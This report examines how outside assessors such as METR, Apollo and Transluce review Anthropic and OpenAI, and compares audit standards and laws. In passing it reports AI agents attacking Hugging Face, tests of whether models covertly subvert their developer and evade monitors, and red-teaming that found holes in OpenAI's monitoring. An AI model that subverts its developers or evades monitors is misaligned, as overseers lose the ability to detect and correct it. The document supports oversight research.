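Anthropic also had to state in the report whether it had reached a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules that tie its precautions to what its models can do. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold, and wrote in the public report that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2".

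METR compared that wording with the company's private figures. It reviewed the risk report's section on misalignment in October and published a review of the section on automated research on 5 November. Its reviewers had read the public and private versions of the report, along with other internal data. KSL quotes their finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". According to Rodriguez, METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers.

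Anthropic's sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it would have been equally true of 1.2, and readers could not tell that the company's own data put it within 2% of the threshold. Nobody can measure progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the uncertainty was about as wide as in METR's published estimate, the chance that the true figure was above 2 was close to one half. An accurate summary would have said that Anthropic did not know whether it had crossed the threshold.

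METR's review was an unusually direct test of a developer's self-reporting, because the same reviewers saw both the public wording and the private numbers behind it. They found that Anthropic had chosen a description that made its position look more comfortable than the data did, though they did not catch it inventing a figure. No reader could have discovered this from the public report.

Anthropic could have made a better defence than the decimal point. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) also reports that the company said in August it did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. That statement compares Anthropic's pace with what it would be without AI, whereas the threshold compares it with Anthropic's past pace. On METR's central figures for October, the company moves at 2 times its past pace and would move at 1.2 times that pace without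 AI. Its pace has therefore doubled by the threshold's comparison, but AI makes it only about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is well short of a doubling.

The threshold's wording favours the comparison with the past. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report alongside the policy, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. METR's review more cautiously called this plausible, and still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low.

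Those two judgements are compatible because the threshold is an early warning. It measures how fast models are improving, so that the company can prepare before they become dangerous. A company can double that pace while its current models still depend on people for the most important research. McCandlish says METR reached this conclusion about Anthropic's models.

The rating may not hold for long, because METR saw no evidence of a shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, since its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more information. METR's May review showed that METR's agreement with a rating doesn't by itself mean that Anthropic's argument for it was sound.

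McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. As far as the coverage shows, that analysis had not appeared when Rodriguez wrote her account. But she reports that Anthropic, in its latest filing for the share sale, says it has now crossed its own line, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic had planned to have much stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development by that point. In the filing, it says only that it is evaluating the implications.

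## On what terms do AI companies admit outside assessors?

METR could study Anthropic's pace of research only because the company agreed to give it access, and other reviews of AI developers have depended on similar arrangements. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results. METR disclosed these terms, but readers still couldn't tell whether OpenAI had asked for changes to the post.

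In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside assessors better terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, matched the pledge on 12 September. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised assessors "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before either company had announced its terms, warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, later became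 one of OpenAI's assessors.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its programme on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets, such as details of computing and training. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to examine this material and publish their conclusions.

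Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them publicly. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and also get access like an employee's. METR is so far the only evaluator in the third tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

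Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. If employees do so, METR can follow up on a passing remark without first negotiating for the relevant files.

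Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. A shorter report on CNA lists the same categories as material Anthropic may redact from METR's publications, though it includes only "certain" details of architecture. This difference matters because METR can tell readers whether withheld information affected its conclusions only if it has seen that information.

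Few people would object to excluding customer data or legal advice, but a model's architecture can bear directly on risk. Suppose Anthropic redesigned a model to do more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in written text. Monitors that read the text would catch less, and anyone judging those monitors would want to know about the redesign. METR might notice that the written reasoning had become shorter without being able to find out why.

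Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. It is not yet clear how narrow the redactions will be in practice. From the November report on its acceleration, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but it treated that study as separate from the embedded programme.

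SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can stop SecureBio from publishing the review. If it does appear, readers won't know whether SecureBio softened a criticism to get approval. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. That would be an improvement, but until then the possibility also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid a dispute with Anthropic.

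### OpenAI's four assessments

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. It said that, depending on what each evaluation needed, they would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). These resources include source code, model checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The table combines accounts from ITPro, Mother Jones and Zvi, and "not stated" means none of the three gives the term.

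| Assessor | Question | Time | Main access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards detect this? | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Not stated | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not stated |
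| Transluce | How good and how broad are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, approved staff | Nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What can a model's internal workings reveal during training? | Not stated | "Deep access" to models and systems | Some findings, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Stating the claims beforehand makes it harder for either side to change the question later. The third claim is much easier to disprove than to prove, because one recorded attempt would refute it, while clean records could mean that OpenAI's monitors had missed an attempt. Apollo's own searches and experiments are therefore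 important, since it would not find missed attempts by looking only at behaviour the monitors had flagged.

METR's assignment is narrower but gives it more freedom. OpenAI chose the training run, but within it METR can set its own priorities, draw its own samples and design experiments to provoke misbehaviour. The run is OpenAI's largest, so it is hardly a trivial choice. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than the survey METR had proposed. METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents. In the week of the announcement, according to ITPro, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". An assessment of one training run is unlikely to explain most of those incidents.

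OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitors but have not yet agreed on its scope. An earlier test suggests that even a short project can be useful. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system after attacking it for three weeks.

Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests, which is useful because a developer's reassuring results are worth little if its tests are poor. But Transluce can't tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and some of the risks that prompted these programmes come from such models. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would give Transluce access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

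Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI than an outside check. Its researchers will study the internal calculations of models during training and help OpenAI correct faults. Zvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Goodfire's findings may still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public will learn about them mainly when Goodfire chooses to publish.

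### When an employee tells Apollo something

Employees often know things that nobody wrote down. Under its terms with OpenAI, quoted by Zvi, Apollo can publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

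Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend because it was slowing down training. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI confirms it or if Apollo finds a two-day gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and the records show no gap, Apollo can report the refusal but not the engineer's account.

Such a rule makes sense because employees can be wrong or repeat gossip, and a careful assessor would want a second source anyway. But OpenAI can decline to confirm a true statement, so the rule restricts Apollo most when the event left no record that Apollo can see.

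A company's refusal to confirm a statement is still some evidence that the statement would damage it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI declines to confirm 90% of true statements that would damage it and 30% of true statements that are merely confidential. A reader who thought the two kinds equally likely would put the chance that an unconfirmed statement was damaging at 75%. But the reader wouldn't know what the statement was, and might not be able to judge how serious the damage would be.

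Apollo also can't choose freely whom it talks to, because OpenAI approves a list of employees. According to Boise State Public Radio, if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Interviews are a much weaker check on a company's answers when the company selects the interviewees. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. An employee with a complaint about her managers may still decide not to approach the assessors if she expects her employer to hear about it first.

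### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three assessments of each developer. The first covers the developer's internal incidents and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. The second covers whether its AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and the third measures how much AI is accelerating its research. According to Reuters, METR also proposed in October that assessors be allowed to interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access. In a passage quoted by Mother Jones, METR wanted access for experiments on unreleased models to be "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including training code.

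Anthropic comes close to this for METR, except for architecture. OpenAI's assessors cover parts of METR's first two topics, but none of them is measuring how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research. Zvi also points out that none is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI lists source code as a possible resource, so some assessors may get the technical access METR wanted, but they will have more trouble learning what employees say to one another.

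Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked readers to imagine being an "employee" on those terms. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Apollo's announcement supports the magazine's account of the restrictions on staff interviews.

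OpenAI's Lama Ahmad defended the programme as giving "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review. A spokesperson said that embedded assessments don't yet have agreed standards and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September. Zvi thinks it plausibly meets those commitments, but objects that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

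The access OpenAI has announced isn't employee-like in the ordinary sense. An employee who finds something odd in a file can ask its author about it, and then anyone the author suggests, while OpenAI's assessors may have to request permission at each step. The company could still fulfil the pledge later, and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin considers these collaborations reasonable if they lead to broader ones.

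Assessors' access is also limited in time. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Apollo's two reports in four months would meet the quarterly minimum for frequency, but its team will leave after that unless OpenAI extends the agreement. A company that knows the end date can postpone an awkward decision until the assessors have gone.

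### Three dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Zvi's summary, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

One of the three, Mikita Balesni, writes that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised access like an employee's, and says nobody had a good answer. All three regard the November programme as a retreat from that promise, and argue that its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

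People who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly, but these three know better than most outsiders what an investigator would need to ask for. Balesni's account is evidence about the negotiations but doesn't settle why OpenAI dismissed him. To judge that, someone independent would have to see what the researchers shared, with whom, and which rule it broke. OpenAI must be able to punish an employee who leaks a model's weights, even to a friendly evaluator.

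The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to assessors, even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three researchers. A researcher deciding whether to answer an assessor's question knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over information shared with outsiders. She may not know exactly what they did wrong, but she can protect herself by saying less. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing what employees may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

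### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's position with that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News. In both cases, outsiders work on the premises and see records that the public can't. The two arrangements differ more in what the outsiders can do when the company objects.

In the United States, federal bank examiners can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examination is a crime. Their agency can order a bank to change its practices. METR can ask questions, read what Anthropic lets it read, and publish. If Anthropic withholds a file, METR's main remedy is to say so publicly.

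A bank cannot dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their findings, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. Experts told Reuters they worry about independence because the companies choose their reviewers. Even a company that never expels an assessor can influence it, since both know the next agreement requires the company's consent.

Bank supervisors are often paid with the banks' money. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its income from fees it charges them. The fees are compulsory, so a bank can't withhold them to punish a critical examiner. METR takes no payment from AI companies, so they can't threaten to stop paying it, but it also can't charge Anthropic for a larger team when there is more to inspect.

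Anthropic's comparison of its programme with bank supervision is unflattering on staffing. In 2012 the Comptroller's office had about 65 examiners stationed at JPMorgan Chase, and they still failed to grasp the size of trades in its London office that cost the bank more than $6 billion. METR has six people at Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they will spend most of their time just keeping up.

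Bank examiners also have rules to check against, such as a legal minimum for a bank's capital. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because they seldom make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly refute, and because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She works for METR but was writing for herself. Apollo's four claims partly answer her first objection, since Apollo could at least refute them, but they don't address the lack of a settled method.

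METR can publish its findings, so people outside Anthropic can criticise them. This is an advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential.

### Too small and too close?

Arithmetic supports Krell's objection about size. At the reading rate assumed earlier, six people would need about 11 years to read the Hugging Face transcripts, so they have to sample them or have AI read them. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate that attack, said the AI agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

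A small team can find widespread problems by sampling records at random, though it will probably miss a single decisive incident. It may miss widespread problems too if it reads only the first records it comes across, which Krell, who works for a company that sells security services, says he has seen auditors do. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, another security company, called Anthropic's decision the best news he had seen all week. Their views are compatible because METR's team of six can find serious problems without being able to rule out others.

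METR's staff may also grow too close to the people they assess. They share an office with Anthropic's researchers and need their help every day. METR admitted leaving some unflattering claims out of its report on four companies, and a commenter on METR's post about it took this as evidence of the "structural limits of voluntary evaluation".

Legal powers don't remove this danger. Carmen Segarra, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, sued the bank in 2013, alleging that it had fired her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her case on legal grounds. Her secret recordings led to a wide debate about whether examiners were too deferential to the banks they supervised.

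METR's strongest answer to doubts about its independence is its funding. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Its donors have pledged enough that it could keep operating if it lost a company's goodwill. Donors can also create bias, because people who fund research into AI risk may be more interested in alarming results than in reassuring ones.

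METR uses many free tokens from the companies, for its engineering as well as its evaluations. In its announcement, Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Under a strict reading of that rule, METR would have to pay for the tokens, since they are worth money. It could probably afford to pay for its routine use, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refused.

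Anthropic's lack of a veto is a good safeguard against it suppressing a finding, but METR could still soften one to stay on good terms with the company. METR helps reduce that risk by publishing the limits of its work, which is how readers learned about the omissions. METR has also called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public. An assessor could cite such standards when insisting on publishing an unwelcome fact, without putting its relationship with the company at stake.

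## What do audit standards and laws require AI developers to show?

An assessor is in a stronger position to get a file that a company would rather keep if a recognised standard or a law entitles her to it. AI companies have only recently faced such standards or laws. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models, with higher levels allowing readers more confidence in the audit's conclusion. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, had just founded AVERI, a nonprofit that calls for such audits.

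### Four levels of assurance

| Level | Access | Time | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters off if needed; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells it | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Some of the model's internal signals; samples of training and test logs; staff interviews | Months | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving it | $1 million or more |
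| AAL-3 | All models, including their weights; any system, decision or relevant employee | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Continuous | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that it tested a system for three weeks and found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could not say whether the company had another, undisclosed model. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, compares its written policies with what staff describe, and checks that the audited model is the one the company has deployed. This should expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but not determined fraud.

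Auditors at AAL-3 also account for the company's computing power, so a large undeclared training run would leave chip time unaccounted for. They should catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high, because the company might have compromised the monitoring equipment.

AAL-4 is meant to withstand cheating by a well-funded developer with a strong motive to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would audit the company without relying on one another's tools. They would use hardware attestation, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and make unannounced visits to data centres. Employees could earn bounties for revealing hidden computing, and specialists would test the verification system by attacking it. Governments would probably have to take part. Much of this depends on technical proofs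 of training that don't yet work at full scale. The paper's estimate for AAL-4 was "possibly late 2027", and only if heavy investment began soon.

Brundage and colleagues put the best assessments of the time at AAL-1, the lowest of four grades. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits to reach it. They knew of no pilot with nonprofit evaluators that had used more than queries to the model, its written reasoning, versions without refusal training, some documents, private assurances from the company and one staff interview. Three of the paper's listed authors work for METR, so they have an interest in how it ranks METR's work, although the grade it gave was low.

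METR has had better access since then. Its assessment of four companies covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026) calls its access to internal models and information "unprecedented". By the criteria in the table, the assessment falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2, because it went deeper than AAL-1 but covered only a month and relied on the companies' answers about their safeguards. METR's later position inside Anthropic looks more like AAL-2. It can't count as AAL-3 while the company withholds its model architecture.

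An audit can also reach conclusions that are correct for the systems it examined but wrong for the company as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions that no customer sees, and an auditor who checks only the public product may miss the most dangerous one. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, so even a thorough audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed the danger. Audits also go out of date. If a company gives a model a new tool or relaxes a filter, the same weights can do things that the auditor never tested. At AAL-3, a certificate would therefore automatically become invalid after any important change.

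### What an evaluator gets to see

Standards for testing a single model also go further than current practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels, which combine access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

With black-box access (AL1), the evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers and written reasoning. With grey-box access (AL2), she can also see the probability the model gives to each possible next token and train the model further on data she chooses. With white-box access (AL3), she can study and change the model's internal calculations.

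Token probabilities matter most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. With grey-box access, she can calculate that rate in one pass by feeding the answer in and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but only if she has already thought of the answer.

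The access levels also differ in what evaluators learn about the developer's own tests. An AL1 evaluator receives the company's assertions about its results, and an AL2 evaluator receives a detailed description of its methods. Only an AL3 evaluator receives the full reports and transcripts, and therefore the raw record. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had yet tried AL3 access on a closed model. They think companies could already offer AL2.

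Evaluators get at least 20 working days under the first two levels and more under AL3. In practice, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even AL3 would not amount to a high assurance level, because an evaluator could know one model thoroughly without knowing how many others the company was running.

### Security objections to deep access

Developers have reason to be cautious about giving outsiders access. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design. An evaluator could misuse a version that never refuses, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally pass ideas between them.

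Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to map these dangers in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies, and rated how much each kind of access would contribute to each kind of harm. The table shows some of their ratings.

| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Copying its abilities | Tampering | Accidental leak |
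|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Medium | Low | – | Low |
| Weights and internals, read only | High | Medium | – | High |
| Weights and internals, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data and test results, which a reviewer of a developer's claims would most want to see, as "high" for accidental leaks. The rating means that such access would be a main cause of a leak if one happened, not that a leak is likely. They call the ratings indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which has an interest in how much outsiders get to see, supported the project, though Hurel and colleagues argue for making access safer and against blanket restriction.

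AI developers' closest example to a leak by an evaluator is from 2023, when Meta gave approved outside researchers unrestricted access to the files of its LLaMA model. The full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. This is a good argument against sending out copies of the weights, but a much weaker one against letting someone examine them on the developer's premises.

Most of the proposed safeguards rely on this difference. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators use some white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or read sensitive documents in a supervised room. Hurel and colleagues add passwords that expire automatically, access limited to what the task requires, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards.

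Some safeguards against theft could weaken the test. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' sessions and having the developer review patterns in their queries, which would help detect theft. But Brundage and colleagues want to stop developers from observing tests, because a developer that knows the questions can prepare its next model for them. One compromise is to let a third party hold the logs and open them only if it suspects a leak. Secure hardware could also keep the questions from the developer, but in the trials Brundage and colleagues describe, Anthropic and the UK institute used only small systems that were not in commercial service.

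### What the laws require

Assurance and access levels are proposals that companies can ignore. The table compares the main laws with the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

| Rule | Must an outsider review? | Largest penalty | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | $1 million | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
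| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Usually, for companies that sign the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| White House accord | Yes, by promise | None | September 2026 |

#### Outside review

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on the risks of new models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the report must describe the involvement of outside evaluators "if any", so a developer need not use any. Earlier California proposals included third-party audits, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes, but legislators left them out of SB 53.

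A law Illinois enacted in July 2026 requires developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year to retain an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The act also sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Capitol News Illinois reported that lawmakers amended the bill to meet concerns from Anthropic and others about what the audit should cover and how to protect company secrets.

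A compliance audit checks only whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer can pass by faithfully running weak tests. Yearly audits also leave long gaps, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding in this industry can become misleading within days or weeks.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and assess their risks. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet those duties. Companies that sign it must normally bring in independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. For risky uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a loan, the provider can carry out some of the required assessments itself, according to Hurel and colleagues. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits*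 (2026) reports that some people read the act and the Code as implying a need for independent auditors, but that reading goes too far for these uses. The EU has postponed the rules for them until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

#### Access to records and the duty to keep them

SB 53 gives no outside reviewer a right to the developer's files. The developer writes its own assessments of the risk from models used inside the company and sends them to the state, normally every three months. Illinois has rules on auditors' access, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. An auditor checking compliance would need to see, for example, who approved a release and which test results they had, but would not obviously need the training logs.

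The Code of Practice promises evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but what counts as sufficient is open to dispute. Charnock and colleagues think its three standards of "appropriate" access match their own three levels, with AL1 as the minimum. The European Commission's powers are the closest in these rules to those of a nuclear inspector. It can demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.

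California lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as ZwillGen explains. Developers must keep the unredacted information for five years. Signatories to the European Code must keep their safety documentation for at least ten years, and Illinois has its own retention rules for audits. These duties would stop a company from discarding an unfavorable report. They help less with re-running a test, because a reviewer also needs the original checkpoint and evaluation transcript.

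#### False statements

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its own framework. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. Because the ban covers misleading statements, a developer can't defend itself just by showing that its words were literally true. Anthropic's description of a 1.97-fold acceleration as "less than a factor of 2" shows how hard such a case could be. Somebody would first have to learn the private figure, and a court would then have to decide whether the wording was material and whether Anthropic had acted reasonably.

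New York's attorney general can sue over false statements and missing reports, according to the governor's office. Illinois also leaves enforcement to its attorney general, and private citizens cannot sue. According to Carahsoft, a technology reseller, the Illinois penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $3 million is 0.015% of that revenue. The European Commission could fine the same company up to $600 million for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

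Illinois may learn more from employees than from the threat of fines. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting process and give monthly updates to any employee who files a report. Staff can also call a state hotline. Engineers know about the undeclared models they worked on, which an auditor may never find if she sees only the files she requests.

#### Promises and proposals

In the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory that misled its auditor would not breach any duty under the accord, though it might break a state law.

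As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Neither bill would have required developers to be audited, though either could have improved the quality of audits.

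US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of the largest models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The department could demand code, training data and weights. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A year later, the United States still had no mandatory national AI rules, and OpenAI called for some, according to Reuters.

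### What financial auditing adds, and where it failed

A company that sells shares to the American public must file accounts that an independent auditor has examined. If the company withholds important records, the auditor can't give a clean opinion, and the company can't meet its filing duty without one. An AI company mostly doesn't face such consequences when it refuses to give METR a file. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to follow the same practice as financial auditors and to treat a refusal of access without a good reason as evidence against the company.

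The energy company Enron was audited every year, as the law required, but still hid large debts before it collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had the access and expertise to object. But Enron was paying Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing about $52 million in fees if it challenged the accounts. Andersen had also helped design some of the arrangements it then audited. As investigators closed in, its staff shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its business.

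Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, made them keep their working papers, and created a board to inspect their work. Chief executives must personally certify their company's accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. None of the state AI laws puts executives at that kind of risk.

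After the reforms, companies still paid their own auditors. Inspectors still find auditors who follow procedures but miss larger problems, and Brundage and colleagues conclude that audits have "a weak track record at detecting deliberate fraud". They would therefore require someone other than the developer to pay for an audit at AAL-3. Illinois requires the developer to hire its own auditor, so its conflict-of-interest rules will have to counter the same incentive that Andersen had.
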